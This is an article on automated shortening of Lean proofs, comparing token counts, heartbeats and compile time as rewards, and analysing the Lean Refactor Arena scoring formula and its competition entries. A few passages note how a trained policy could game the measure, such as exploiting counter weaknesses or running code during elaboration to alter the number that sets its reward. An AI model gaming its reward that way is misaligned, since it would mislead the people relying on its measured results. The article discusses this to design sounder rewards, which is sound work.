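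Repairing failed rewrites was less effective than sampling new ones. When Gu and colleagues gave Goedel-Prover-V2 the broken miniF2F rewrites and Lean's error messages, it fixed 62% of them. Most of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals, and even after the linter cleaned them up, fewer than 5% were shorter than the best rewrite ProofOptimizer had already found.

Some evidence suggests that short proofs make better training data. Gu and colleagues trained the same base model on two versions of the same set of proofs, one averaging 147 tokens and the other 85. The model trained on the shorter proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F. This is a small difference between two runs, but it gives no sign that the shortened proofs were worse to learn from.

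### What happened to compile time

Most of the shortened proofs also ran faster. On miniF2F, 114 of 194 ran more than 10% faster than the originals, and 56 of those ran more than 50% faster. On PutnamBench, 50 of 75 ran more than 10% faster, and 22 of those ran more than 50% faster. Proofs that were slow originally tended to speed up the most.

Larger token cuts did not reliably bring larger gains, as with Seed-Prover's four proofs from the 2025 Olympiad. Gu and colleagues shortened these proofs one lemma at a time, using about 3,000 GPU-hours per problem.

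| Problem | Tokens before | Tokens after | Seconds before | Seconds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 399.7 | 392.3 |
| 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 39.7 | 39.1 |
| 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 453.8 | 362.5 |
| 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 61.0 | 33.7 |

The proofs of Problems 3 and 5 both lost slightly more than half their tokens. The shortened proof of Problem 5 took 45% less time, while that of Problem 3 took 1.5% less. The shortening evidently didn't remove whatever was slow in the proof of Problem 3.

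Before starting on these proofs, Gu and colleagues had to replace calls to `exact?` and `apply?`, which search the library for a lemma that fits, with the proofs they found. Their script counts `exact?` as two tokens, and naming the lemma and its arguments usually takes more. Without this step, a token penalty would reward a policy for leaving the search in the proof, where Lean repeats it at every compile.

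Some of the shortened miniF2F proofs were much slower than the originals. Gu and colleagues print two examples of speedups and two of slowdowns:

| Theorem | What the shorter proof changed | Seconds before | Seconds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `imo_1983_p6` | dropped most of the hints to `nlinarith` | 5.57 | 1.20 |
| `mathd_numbertheory_765` | replaced a search through cases with `omega` | 2.50 | 0.50 |
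| `aime_1984_p1` | replaced a formula with sums written out in full | 0.91 | 10.84 |
| `mathd_numbertheory_711` | dropped a test that ruled out most cases | 4.87 | 74.63 |

### A sum written out in full

The theorem `aime_1984_p1` is about a sequence of rational numbers in which each term is 1 more than the previous one. If u₁ + u₂ + … + u₉₈ = 137, then u₂ + u₄ + … + u₉₈ = 93.

The original proof follows the usual method. It shows that uₙ = u₀ + n, which turns the first sum into 98u₀ + 4,851 and the second into 49u₀ + 2,450. Since the first sum is 137, 49u₀ must be −2,357, and the second sum is −2,357 + 2,450 = 93. This takes more than 50 lines of Lean. ProofOptimizer's version has two:

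```
simp_all [Finset.sum_range_succ]
linarith
```

The lemma `Finset.sum_range_succ` splits the last term off a sum. `simp_all` applies it 98 times to the first sum and 49 times to the second, until no summation sign remains. It also applies the rule uₙ₊₁ = uₙ + 1 to the terms, so u₉₈ becomes u₉₇ + 1, then u₉₆ + 1 + 1, and so on down to u₀. If `simp_all` expanded every term without merging anything, the first sum would contain 1 + 2 + … + 98 = 4,851 separate 1s and the second would contain 2,450. `linarith` then has to collect the terms in these expressions and produce a certificate. Each rewrite also needs a justification in the proof term, and Gu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the large terms that result.

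The original proof also writes out a 98-term sum when it adds the numbers from 1 to 98, but that step is fast because the terms are plain numerals, which `norm_num` can add as it goes. The slow version writes out a sum of unknowns that themselves need expanding.

The shorter proof has five tokens and takes almost 12 times as long. If the sums had ten times as many terms, the same two lines would still have five tokens, but Lean would have far more to expand.

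### A filter that looked redundant

The theorem `mathd_numbertheory_711` states that if two positive whole numbers m and n have greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112, then m + n is at least 72. Both proofs start from mn = 8 × 112 = 896. They then assume that m + n is below 72, so m and n are each at most 71, and derive a contradiction by trying values.

The original proof splits on m first, which gives 71 cases. In each case it runs `try omega`, which closes the goal if `omega` can prove it and otherwise leaves it unchanged. When m is 5, the equation becomes 5n = 896, which has no whole-number solution, so `omega` closes the case without splitting on n. When m is 16, n has to be 56, and their sum is 72, which is not below 72. Only m = 28 and m = 32 remain, because 28 × 32 = 896 and 28 + 32 = 60. The proof splits on n for those two values of m and rules them out because the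 greatest common divisor of 28 and 32 is 4 rather than 8. Lean handles roughly 71 + 2 × 71 = 213 cases in total.

ProofOptimizer's version ends with

```
interval_cases m <;> interval_cases n <;> simp_all
```

This splits on n for every value of m, so `simp_all` has to close about 5,000 cases. The number of cases goes up about 24-fold and the running time about 15-fold.

The script counts `(try omega) <;>` as five tokens. A proof without this filter is still correct, because the last tactic can close all the cases that `omega` would have ruled out. Scoring by token count therefore favors removing the filter, and pruning like NanoProof's could delete it too.

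### When shorter is also faster

The theorem `mathd_numbertheory_765` shows why a penalty shouldn't simply discourage automation. Here x is a negative integer, 24x leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 1,199, and the goal is x ≤ −449. The original proof assumes the goal is false and checks all 448 values from −448 to −1. The short proof uses only the automated tactic `omega` and takes a fifth of the time.

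`omega` is faster because it handles all the values at once. The remainder condition says that 24x = 1199q + 15 for some integer q, which has the solutions x = 1199t − 449 for integer t. If x lies between −448 and −1, then 1199t lies between 1 and 448, which is impossible. Goedel-Prover-V2 didn't find the one-word proof in 64 attempts, so here the pressure to save tokens led to a better method.

In the more ordinary example from the 1983 Olympiad, the original proof gives `nlinarith` 18 hints and the shortened proof gives it 6. `nlinarith` multiplies its inequalities in pairs, so 18 hints can produce 171 products among themselves, counting squares, while 6 can produce 21. Each hint also uses tokens, so removing hints reduces both the token count and the running time.

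Shortening the proof reduced Lean's work in the two faster cases and increased it in the two slower ones. Neither the number of tokens saved nor the name of the tactic distinguishes these cases, so a developer has to run the proofs and measure them. For example, `omega` is the whole of one fast proof and the filter missing from one slow proof.

### Selecting by heartbeats

Gu and colleagues did this in a second run. They used the same expert-iteration model and the same eight rounds of sampling, but in each round they kept the correct rewrite with the fewest heartbeats instead of the fewest tokens. The results for the 194 miniF2F proofs were:

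| | Selected by tokens | Selected by heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, from 334 tokens | 75 | 96 |
| Average cut in tokens | 87.9% | 81.3% |
| Proofs more than 10% faster | 114 | 138 |
| Proofs more than 50% faster | 56 | 81 |

The mean heartbeat count fell from 36,300 to 10,400, and the average cut per proof was 57.0%. On PutnamBench, heartbeats fell by an average of 39.5% and tokens by 49.2%. Selecting by token count instead cut tokens by an average of 57.2%.

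Selecting proofs by heartbeats eliminated the short but slow ones. In Gu and colleagues' plot of running times, every miniF2F proof selected this way takes about as long as the original or less. This is partly automatic, because a rewrite never replaces the current proof if it uses more heartbeats. But the plot measures running time in seconds, so it also confirms that heartbeats track running time well enough to catch cases like the two above.

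Using the linter to remove tactics that do nothing shortened the miniF2F proofs by an average of 9.2%, but it cut their heartbeats by only 0.2%. A heartbeat penalty would barely discourage such tactics, so a developer who wants readable proofs would need to penalize tokens too, or run the linter. Gu and colleagues suggest combining length and heartbeats in future work, and the competition that Rao and colleagues entered scores proofs on both.

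### What the heartbeat run leaves untested

In the second run, Gu and colleagues used heartbeats only to choose which candidates to keep. They did not retrain the model on heartbeats, so every candidate came from a model trained to write proofs with fewer tokens, and most were short before any selection. The 81.3% cut in length is therefore weak evidence that a heartbeat penalty would produce short proofs.

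A policy trained on heartbeats might write different proofs. It might spell out an argument over 30 lines because each line uses few heartbeats, a style that a model trained to save tokens would rarely propose. It might also exploit the weaknesses of the counter described in section 1, such as work on another thread or slow steps in lemmas outside the count. Selecting among a few thousand rewrites optimizes a measure much less strongly than training does, so the absence of such tricks here is weak evidence that a long training run would avoid them.

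The timings of the token-trained proofs are similarly limited because they come from the expert-iteration model, so they don't show how often reinforcement learning on tokens would lead to slow proofs. Gu and colleagues point out that their training method would also work with execution time in place of length, but they report no such run. They released their shortened proofs but not the model, so others can time the proofs but can't continue the training. In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) timed the released proofs again and described compile cost as an underused training signal.

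A time limit is a crude way to make a reward depend on compile time, and a short limit can leave the prover solving fewer problems. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) compares limits of 60 and 13 seconds per proof in the reinforcement learning of an 8-billion-parameter prover. The shorter limit was meant to save training time, not to teach the prover to write fast proofs. After one pass through the training data, the prover trained with the 60-second limit solved 62.4% of 488 miniF2F problems in a single attempt, and the one trained with the 13-second limit solved 59.8%. The shorter limit withholds the reward from some valid proofs, so the prover can't learn from them. A penalty that rises gradually with heartbeats would still give a slow, correct proof part of its reward.

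## When shorter proofs compile more slowly: Lean Refactor and Lean Pool

A developer who wants to discourage slow proofs could penalize compile time directly. It is the time users and training servers spend on a proof, and it includes everything Lean does with the proof, from failed searches to the kernel's check. Two projects from 2026 illustrate how compile time behaves as a measure. Lu and colleagues timed single proofs before and after their system, Lean Refactor, rewrote them. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, timed builds of an entire archive of formalized mathematics before and after changes meant to shorten it or speed it up.

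### Strategies with a speedup attached

ProofOptimizer is a model trained to shorten proofs. Lean Refactor instead uses a general-purpose model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, without further training, and adds advice to its prompt from a bank of 9,237 rewriting strategies. For example, if a proof shows that two matrices are equal with a separate `have` for every entry, one strategy is to split on the row and column indices and finish all the cases with one call to `simp`.

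To build the bank, Lu and colleagues collected 200,000 pairs, each a long and a short proof of the same theorem. They timed both proofs and had a model describe the changes between them. After merging duplicate strategies, they labeled each remaining strategy with the median speedup of the pairs it came from. The labels are rough because when a pair involved several changes, each got credit for the whole speedup. Also, when a theorem's proof had fewer than 50 tokens, a model produced the long version by padding the short one, so some of the measured speedup comes from removing the padding.

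To rewrite a proof, the system cuts it into chunks of 5, 10 and 20 lines and looks up strategies for each chunk. An embedding model turns the chunk and every strategy into vectors, and the standard version picks the strategies whose vectors point most nearly in the same direction as the chunk's, without considering their effect on compile time. The other version collects similar strategies and then reranks them by speedup. For a case analysis, for example, it would favor a strategy that usually halves compile time over a slightly closer match that usually slows proofs down.

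Reranking makes slow rewrites less likely, but the published algorithm doesn't reject them. It keeps a rewrite if it compiles and is shorter than the current proof, without comparing compile times. Lu and colleagues changed only the retrieval rule when they switched the goal from length to compile time. By contrast, when Gu and colleagues selected proofs by heartbeats, they never replaced a proof with one that used more.

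### Three lines against 130

Lu and colleagues illustrate the conflict between length and time with `amc12_2001_p21`, a miniF2F problem about four natural numbers. Given that abcd = 8!, ab + a + b = 524, bc + b + c = 146 and cd + c + d = 104, the goal is a − d = 10. The short proof is

```
norm_num [Nat.factorial] at h0
have : b <= 525 := by nlinarith
interval_cases b <;> simp_all <;> nlinarith
```

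The last line splits the goal into 526 cases, one for each value of b from 0 to 525. Lean runs `simp_all` on every case, then `nlinarith` on any goals that remain.

The long proof has more than 130 lines and compiles more than 20 times as fast. It starts by adding 1 to both sides of the last three equations, which then factor:

(a + 1)(b + 1) = 525, (b + 1)(c + 1) = 147, (c + 1)(d + 1) = 105.

Since b + 1 divides both 525 and 147, it divides their greatest common divisor, 21. Similarly, c + 1 divides 147 and 105, so it also divides 21. The product of b + 1 and c + 1 is 147, so one of them is 7 and the other is 21. If b + 1 were 7, then a, b, c and d would be 74, 6, 20 and 4, and their product would be 35,520 instead of 8! = 40,320. So b is 20 and c is 6, which gives a = 24 and d = 14 without checking hundreds of cases.

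The short proof could also be faster at the same length. The equation bc + b + c = 146 implies that b is at most 146, so replacing 525 with 146 would cut the number of cases from 526 to 147, provided `nlinarith` can still prove the bound. A token penalty would not reward this change because the token count stays the same.

Gu and colleagues found that proof length and heartbeats were generally correlated. But they were comparing proofs of different theorems, and a hard theorem needs both more text and more computation. Reinforcement learning usually compares several proofs of the same theorem, and the shortened Olympiad proofs in section 3 showed that halving a proof's text can save almost no time or nearly half of it. A strong correlation across a benchmark therefore doesn't justify using length as a substitute for time in a reward.

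### Two averages with opposite signs

Lu and colleagues timed five compilations of each proof, excluding the time spent loading libraries. They report the mean percentage reduction in compile time and the mean number of seconds saved. A negative percentage means compile time rose.

| | miniF2F, mean % cut | miniF2F, seconds saved | PutnamBench, mean % cut | PutnamBench, seconds saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
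| ProofOptimizer, selected by length | −12.89 | 0.97 | 21.14 | 8.16 |
| Lean Refactor, no strategies | 26.56 | 3.02 | 36.32 | 7.05 |
| Lean Refactor, random strategies | 28.42 | 3.11 | 35.10 | 6.77 |
| Lean Refactor, similar strategies | −103.98 | 1.46 | 37.11 | 8.97 |
| Lean Refactor, reranked by speedup | 30.17 | 3.14 | 42.62 | 10.01 |

With similar strategies, the average miniF2F proof took about twice as long by the first measure and 1.46 seconds less by the second. Both figures can be right. Suppose nine proofs go from 10 seconds to 6, and one goes from 1 second to 12. Each of the nine improves by 40%, and the tenth gets worse by 1,100%, so the mean relative change is

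(9 × 40 − 1,100) / 10 = −74%.

The nine proofs save 36 seconds in total and the tenth takes 11 seconds longer, so the mean saving is 2.5 seconds. The tenth proof has a large effect on the percentage because its original compile time was so short, and a slowdown, unlike a saving, can exceed 100%.

ProofOptimizer's two slow proofs from section 3 have the same effect. In Gu and colleagues' timings, one became 1,091% slower and the other 1,432%. Across 194 proofs, those two alone lower the mean by 13 percentage points, about the whole deficit in the table. The mean can therefore be negative even though most of the proofs became faster.

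Similar strategies also produced the shortest proofs. They cut the token count of miniF2F proofs by an average of 88.4%, compared with 83.4% for the same system without strategies, but a few proofs took many times longer to compile.

The miniF2F results give only limited support for the speedup labels, because reranking did far better than similarity alone but only slightly better than random strategies or none. Its lead over random strategies was 0.03 seconds per proof, and the standard deviation across the five compilations was 0.04 or 0.05 seconds for each method. On miniF2F, reranking mostly just avoided the harm done by using similarity alone. It helped more on PutnamBench and on 66 theorems from Seed-Prover 1.5's solutions to two 2025 Putnam problems, where the mean cut was 60% with reranking and 50% with no strategies.

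### Averaging a penalty over a batch

The choice of average can also change which system looks better. On PutnamBench, ProofOptimizer's proofs saved more seconds of compile time than those Lean Refactor wrote with no strategies, but their mean percentage reduction was smaller. Total seconds are the better measure for someone who has to compile the whole collection. A training run needs a number for each proof that still makes sense when the algorithm averages it with others.

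An uncapped percentage works badly as a reward. For example, a proof that compiles in 1 second might have eight rewrites, seven of which take 0.4, 0.5, and so on up to 1 second, while the eighth takes 12. If the reward is the fraction of time saved, the seven earn between 0.6 and 0, and the eighth earns −11. The average is about −1.11, so under the version of GRPO described in section 3, even the rewrite that saves nothing has an advantage of 1.11, and the best has 1.71. The update therefore reinforces all seven, and their advantages differ much less in relative terms than their rewards do. Although the eighth rewrite is correct, it also earns far less than a broken one, which gets 0.

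Giving the slow rewrite 0 instead of −11 fixes both problems. The average becomes 0.26, and the seven advantages range from −0.26 to 0.34. But a 12-second rewrite and a 120-second rewrite now get the same reward. Using the logarithm of the time ratio would distinguish them without letting either dominate, since the logarithms of 12 and 120 are about 2.5 and 4.8. For the ten proofs in the earlier example, the average logarithm corresponds to a 19% cut in time, which is a fair description of a set in which nine proofs improved and one got much worse. The developer would still have to scale the penalty so that a correct proof always earns more than a failed one.

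Penalizing raw seconds instead gives more weight to theorems whose rewrites differ more in compile time. If the rewrites of one theorem differ by a minute and those of another by half a second, the first theorem has 120 times as much influence on the update. Many versions of GRPO correct for this by dividing the advantages by the spread of rewards within each group. But when all eight rewrites take nearly the same time, the division magnifies small differences, many of which are noise.

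### How noisy the clock is

Compile times vary modestly between runs when little else is running on the machine. *Formalizing Flag Algebras in Lean* (2026) gives timings for seven large files that check computer-generated certificates for results in graph theory. Each file compiled five times on its own on a 20-core desktop computer. The gap between the fastest and slowest runs was at most 4.1% of the median, and at most 1% for the three largest files. One of the smaller files took between 15.9 and 16.5 seconds.

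Timings of short proofs are less dependable. Across the five compilations of the reranked miniF2F proofs, the standard deviation was 0.04 seconds, but this was for an average over 194 proofs, where individual errors partly cancel. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation for one proof would be about 14 times as large, or roughly half a second. Many miniF2F proofs compile in a few seconds or less, so a reward based on a single timing could easily rank two of them in the wrong order. A training server that checks hundreds of proofs at once would make such mistakes more likely. Compiling each proof five times would help but would take five times as much computation.

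Counting processor instructions avoids some of this. The Lean Kernel Arena, which compares programs that check finished proof terms, lists an instruction count and a calculated CPU time next to the measured time so that results from different hardware are comparable.

Lu and colleagues used heartbeats to measure 180 proofs from four research projects, including the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each project spreads its proofs over many files. While compiling a proof, Lean also resolves imports and processes neighboring declarations, and the kernel may reuse cached results. Lu and colleagues found no stable way to assign a share of the elapsed time to one proof, but Lean can count heartbeats for a single declaration. Delta Lab AI's *Lean Refactor Arena*, the competition that grew out of this task, also uses heartbeats, as a second measure alongside length.

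Heartbeats remove most of the noise, but the average percentage change and the average absolute change can still point in opposite directions. On 45 proofs from a companion to Terence Tao's analysis textbook, similar strategies raised heartbeats by an average of 14.4%, even though they saved an average of 3,049 units per proof. The reverse happened on the proofs from Fermat's Last Theorem when no strategies were used. The mean percentage improved by 0.4%, but the average proof used 946 more units, presumably because a few proofs that already used many heartbeats ended up using even more. Reranking improved both averages in all four projects, with mean cuts of 3% to 11%. Those gains are much smaller than on competition problems, perhaps because people had already tidied many of the proofs.

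### Timing a whole library

Each time someone rebuilds a library, its proofs have to be compiled again. Lean Pool held 211 projects and about 3.2 million lines of Lean in September 2026. AI agents import projects into it, repair them when Lean or Mathlib changes, and regularly try to make them shorter and faster. Ilin later rebuilt the complete library as it stood before and after each of five accepted changes, using the same virtual machine and settings.

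| Change | Lines removed | Build minutes | CPU hours | Peak memory, GiB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler proof searches | 511 | 5.30 → 5.25 | 0.96 → 0.94 | 15.60 → 15.57 |
| Library-wide compression | 45,217 | 16.11 → 15.59 | 4.04 → 3.90 | 26.12 → 26.85 |
| Proof golfing by a contributor | 12,515 | 21.83 → 23.01 | 5.51 → 5.81 | 25.95 → 24.58 |
| Simpler certificates | 513 | 30.22 → 29.13 | 7.66 → 7.38 | 21.02 → 20.89 |
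| Lower elaboration cost | 54,965 | 28.46 → 26.82 | 7.20 → 6.78 | 19.81 → 19.55 |

The number of lines removed is a poor guide to the time saved. Simplifying certificates removed 513 lines and saved over a minute, but the library-wide compression removed 88 times as many lines and saved half a minute. Golfing, which means rewriting proofs to be as short as possible, removed 12,515 lines but made the build 5.4% slower, although peak memory fell by about 5%. Some of the removed lines belonged to declarations that the changes deleted or reorganized, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of shortening proofs.

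Each build ran only once, on a machine that was also running background work, so the 1.1% saving in the first row could easily be noise. The slowdown from golfing is more credible, because CPU time, which excludes time spent waiting for other programs, rose by the same 5.4%. But competition for the processor's caches can also raise CPU time, so it would be worth repeating the builds. Ilin doesn't explain the slowdown. The most obvious explanation is that short calls to heavy automation replaced explicit steps, as in the single-proof examples, but the totals can't confirm this.

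Builds of individual projects also gave mixed results. A development about Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem in operator algebras, gained 31 lines and went from 118.0 to 93.7 seconds. Another, on quantum games played in parallel, lost only 32 lines and went from 141.9 to 86.1 seconds. A project on martingale inequalities lost 1,064 lines and became 19% faster. These examples show that build time can fall a lot with little change in length. The archive accepted all of these changes, several of them because they saved time, so they can't be used to estimate how often shortening a project slows it down.

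Whole-library timing is too coarse to reward a single proof. A proof that takes ten extra seconds adds less than 1% to a 20-minute build even if everything else waits for it, and perhaps nothing if other processor cores have work to do. The total is also a poor measure of kernel time, which made up 4% of Mathlib's build in a 2023 breakdown from Lean's developers. The search for typeclass instances took 45%, and the simplifier and other tactics took 27%. A compile-time penalty on proofs like Mathlib's would therefore mostly penalize elaboration.

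Deciding whether to accept a change to a library involves much the same measurement problem as setting a reward. Lean Pool's profiler lists heartbeats and elapsed time for each changed file, but only as advice to reviewers. Tau Ceti, an AI-written mathematics library, requires a performance comparison before merging. According to Ilin, it compares the number of instructions the processor completes, falls back on CPU time when that count isn't available, and treats heartbeats as advisory. It also isolates the code under test from the program that records the counts. A training run needs the same separation, since a policy that can run its own code during elaboration might otherwise change the number that determines its reward.

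## Scoring length and heartbeats together: the Lean Refactor Arena

A penalty on tokens doesn't catch slow proofs, and a penalty on heartbeats does little about tactics that have no effect. The Lean Refactor Arena scores proofs on both tokens and heartbeats. Delta Lab AI organized the competition for a workshop on AI for verifiable coding at NeurIPS 2026, a machine learning conference. Entrants receive theorems with working proofs and submit better proofs of the same statements. The final round, in early November 2026, had 60 problems, ten from each of six sources. These were PutnamBench and Lean Pool, both mentioned earlier, and PhysLib (physics), CSLib (computer science), ArkLib (cryptographic proof systems) and Strata (semantics of programming languages).

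When collecting problems, Delta Lab AI asked for long proofs that use many heartbeats, because a short proof leaves nothing to shorten and one that uses few heartbeats seldom contains real search. The text of each theorem also had to be identical, byte for byte, in copies of its project built for different versions of Lean. *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the original proofs in the final round have between 4 and 5,538 tokens, with a median of about 1,095. This choice of problems makes reducing length and reducing heartbeats look more compatible than they are in general. A slow proof of a thousand tokens usually leaves room to do both, whereas an already short proof may force a choice between them.

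### The formula

Let L₀ and H₀ be the tokens and heartbeats of the original proof, and L and H those of the new one. Let V be the share of the problem's listed Lean versions on which the new proof compiles unchanged. Then

score = (100/3) · [(1 − L/L₀) + (1 − H/H₀) + V].

The original proof scores 33.33, because the first two terms are 0 and V is 1. A submission scores 0 if it fails on the problem's main Lean version, changes the statement or uses a forbidden construct. An entrant's result is the mean score over all 60 problems. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) explains that the token count covers only the proof, but the heartbeat count covers the whole declaration. Lean has to elaborate the theorem's statement too, so no proof can bring H down to 0.

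One example of a nearly perfect score is on `putnam_1964_b2`, Problem B2 of the 1964 Putnam competition. The problem concerns a set X with n ≥ 1 elements and a family F of subsets of X. Any two members of F overlap, and no subset outside F overlaps every member of F. The goal is to prove that F has 2ⁿ⁻¹ members.

The proof pairs each subset A with its complement. F can't contain both, since they don't overlap. Suppose it contains neither. Because A is outside F, some member B of F doesn't overlap A, so B lies inside the complement. By the same reasoning, some member C lies inside A. But then B and C don't overlap, which is impossible. So F contains exactly one subset from each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs.

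The original Lean proof has 294 lines and 1,754 tokens, and uses about 134,500 heartbeat units. The winning attempt in Rao and colleagues' search has 27 tokens and uses 797 units. It cuts tokens by 98.46% and heartbeats by 99.41%, and it compiles on every listed version (100%), so its score is (98.46 + 99.41 + 100)/3 = 99.29.

### What one token is worth

Removing a token raises the score by 100/(3L₀), and removing a heartbeat unit raises it by 100/(3H₀), so removing one token raises the score as much as removing H₀/L₀ heartbeat units. Rao and colleagues found that this ratio ranges from 1.5 to 16,013 units per token across the 60 problems, with a median of 29. The lowest ratio is for a Lean Pool proof with 2,879 tokens and 4,191 units, and the highest is for the four-token physics proof from section 1.

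The same edit can therefore raise the score on one problem and lower it on another. Suppose replacing `simp` with `simp only [a, b, c]` saves 500 units because Lean no longer tries its whole default set of lemmas. The edit adds eight tokens: `only`, two brackets, three names and two commas. Those tokens are equivalent to 12 units at the lowest rate and 232 at the median rate, so the edit raises the score at either rate. On `putnam_1964_b2`, where one token counts as much as about 77 units, they are equivalent to about 616 units, which is more than the edit saves, so the score falls.

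Cheng gives a real case from Strata, a theorem about type checking called `liftBVars_typeCheck`. The original has 209 tokens and uses 17,562 units, so a token is worth 84. Two of Cheng's rewrites use the same idea, an induction that follows the recursion of the type checker:

| | Tokens | Heartbeat units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 209 | 17,562 | 33.33 |
| Shorter rewrite | 23 | 2,973 | 90.69 |
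| Longer rewrite | 25 | 1,657 | 92.86 |

The longer rewrite restricts which lemmas its automated tactics may use. This adds two tokens but saves 1,316 units, which are worth about 16 tokens. A token penalty would have favored the shorter, slower proof.

But the exchange rate depends on the original proof, which may be needlessly wordy. If the same theorem had come with a 26-token proof that used 17,562 units, a token would have been worth about 675 units, and the shorter of the same two rewrites would have won. This is tolerable in a competition, since everyone gets the same originals. A developer who trains a prover from scratch has no original to divide by and has to choose the rate directly.

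### A bounded gain and an unbounded loss

A proof can't have fewer than zero tokens, so shortening it can never earn more than 100% on length. Heartbeats can increase without limit, and Cheng confirms that the Arena sets no floor on the loss. Consider an original with 200 tokens and 6,000 units, and a two-token replacement, `by grind`, that uses 18,000. The replacement is 99% shorter, but its heartbeat term is −200%, so its score is

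(99 − 200 + 100)/3 = −0.33,

compared with 33.33 for the original. At 30 units per token, the 198 tokens saved are worth 5,940 units, and the replacement uses 12,000 more than the original did. It would have broken even at 11,940 units, just under twice the original cost. Any proof that doubles the heartbeats scores below an original that compiles on every listed version, however short the new proof is.

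This rules out the short, slow proofs from section 3. The five-token proof of `aime_1984_p1` took almost 12 times as long as the original. If its heartbeats rose by the same factor, it would score about −300. Submitting it instead of the original would then lower an entrant's mean over the 60 problems by more than five points.

An entrant can avoid that loss by submitting the original proof. A policy in training has no such protection. If the formula is used as a reward, a slow, correct proof can score lower than a broken one, which is the same flaw as the uncapped percentage in section 4. For example, a rewrite with the original's length and slightly more than twice its heartbeats scores below 0.

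The formula also has the opposite weakness, because once a proof takes far less computation to check than the original, reducing that computation further barely raises the score. Halving the 797 units that remain in the short proof of `putnam_1964_b2` would add only 0.1 points, about as much as removing five tokens.

### Two searches

Rao and colleagues at Emergence AI entered the closed track, which allows commercial models and up to $3 of model calls per problem. Their entry searches for better proofs of each theorem separately. An OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, writes a proof or edits an earlier one, and Lean measures the result. A new proof replaces the current best only if its full score is higher. The model receives the exchange rate, the heartbeats each tactic uses, and the heartbeats the statement uses with no real proof attached, which is the floor for H.

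The search also uses the exchange rate to stop candidates early once they can no longer win. If the best proof so far has 60 tokens and 3,000 units, and a token is worth 30 units, then a 40-token candidate can use up to 3,000 + 20 × 30 = 3,600 units before it scores worse than the best proof, so Lean stops it at that limit. About 5% of the candidates reach their limit. A program without a language model then tries small edits to the winning proof, such as deleting steps and trimming lists of lemmas, and a separate program compiles the whole file again to confirm the score.

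The entry from the University of California, Riverside, competed in the open track, which requires open-weight models and allows four A100 GPUs for 48 hours. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring*. They ran one long session per problem with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, all 60 at the same time. For the first 60% of the time, the model looked for structurally different proofs. It then refined the best ones, making one concrete change per check.

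| | Emergence AI | UC Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate proofs | 13,429 | 53,972 |
| Share that compiled | 55% | 28% |
| Mean cut in tokens | 80.2% | 62.5% |
| Mean cut in heartbeats | 83.4% | 77.0% |
| Mean share of Lean versions | 100% | 98.3% |
| Score | 87.88 | 79.25 |

Neither score was the best in its track. The top entry in the closed track scored 92.57, according to Cheng, whose own entry came eighth with 86.31. Milikic and colleagues, who won the open track, measured their mean score at 82.18. They used the same Qwen model and the same number of A100s as the Riverside team, so their lead of about three points must come from how they ran the search or from luck.

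The UC Riverside entry lost a little on compatibility because two of its proofs compile on only one of their two listed versions. Every better candidate for those theorems relied on a lemma that exists only in the newer version. Losing half of V costs 50 percentage points, so the lemma was worth using only if it gained more than that on length and heartbeats combined. (The 98.3% also settles a detail of the formula. Rao and colleagues count only the versions other than the main one, which would give 58/60, or 96.7%. Counting each of the two proofs as half gives 59/60.)

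The two entries are about 18 points apart on length but only 6 apart on heartbeats. Length also took longer to improve in Zhang and colleagues' development runs on 15 practice problems. Doubling the model's requests from 400 to 800 per problem raised the cut in tokens from 60.7% to 67.9%, but raised the cut in heartbeats only from 81.8% to 82.7%. This is probably because one or two slow tactics often use most of a proof's heartbeats, so replacing them achieves most of the possible reduction, while tokens are spread over the whole text and have to be removed bit by bit.

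Neither team fine-tuned its models. Their results show how far a capable model can push this score when it searches for hours under instructions that explain the rules, but not which habits a model would develop if the score were its training reward.

### More attempts for the same money

Rao and colleagues ran their system 25 times on the practice problems and four times on the final ones, and concluded that the score rose with the number of candidates they could measure for $3. The clearest evidence comes from the last two runs, which used the same system and spent almost the same amount, but the final run bought its model calls at half price. The number of candidates rose from 7,335 to 13,429, and the score rose by 1.03 points, with improvements on 49 of the 60 problems. Individual runs vary by about half a point, so the gain is probably real, although they ran each setting only once.

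An earlier switch from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Sol added 2 points on the practice problems. Rao and colleagues attribute the gain to Sol's lower price, since a turn with Astra cost about three times as much. But in their figures, Sol also scored higher after equal numbers of turns, by 84.7 to 78.5 after five and by 89.4 to 88.4 after 16, so it may simply have been better at the task.

An early design wasted money by letting the model manage its own budget. The model stopped after spending $1.00 to $1.40 and making two to eight attempts. The final system never mentions the budget to the model and waits until the money is nearly gone before telling it to finish.

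Suggesting lemmas and lengthening the prompt either made no measurable difference or lowered the score slightly. Forcing the model to try different kinds of proof lowered the score by 1.2 points, and splitting the $3 budget into two attempts lowered it by 1.9. On most problems the search had settled on the structure of its final proof within four to eight turns, and 61% of all candidates were near-copies of the current best.

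Small edits alone achieve much less. The program without a language model raised the mean score of the original practice proofs from 33.33 to 43.68. On one Strata theorem, it tested 2,302 edits and shortened the proof from 313 tokens to 189, while the language model found a different argument that took 34 tokens.

### Getting the counts right

The Arena doesn't publish the program that measures submissions, so each team had to build its own and check it against the lengths the organizers had released. An ordinary language-model tokenizer matched none of the 15 practice lengths (section 1). Lean's own lexer came close, but Rao and colleagues had to correct how it counted holes, pipes and single dots. Cheng instead rebuilt Gu and colleagues' script, which then matched all 15 practice lengths and 54 of the 60 final ones. The other six were off by at most five tokens.

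A small miscount can matter on a short proof. The largest disagreement between Rao and colleagues' own scores and the official ones was 2.78 points on a single problem, because the Arena counts one token twice. The original proof has 12 tokens, so each token changes the score by 100/(3 × 12) = 2.78 points. On a proof of median length, a token changes the score by 0.03 points.

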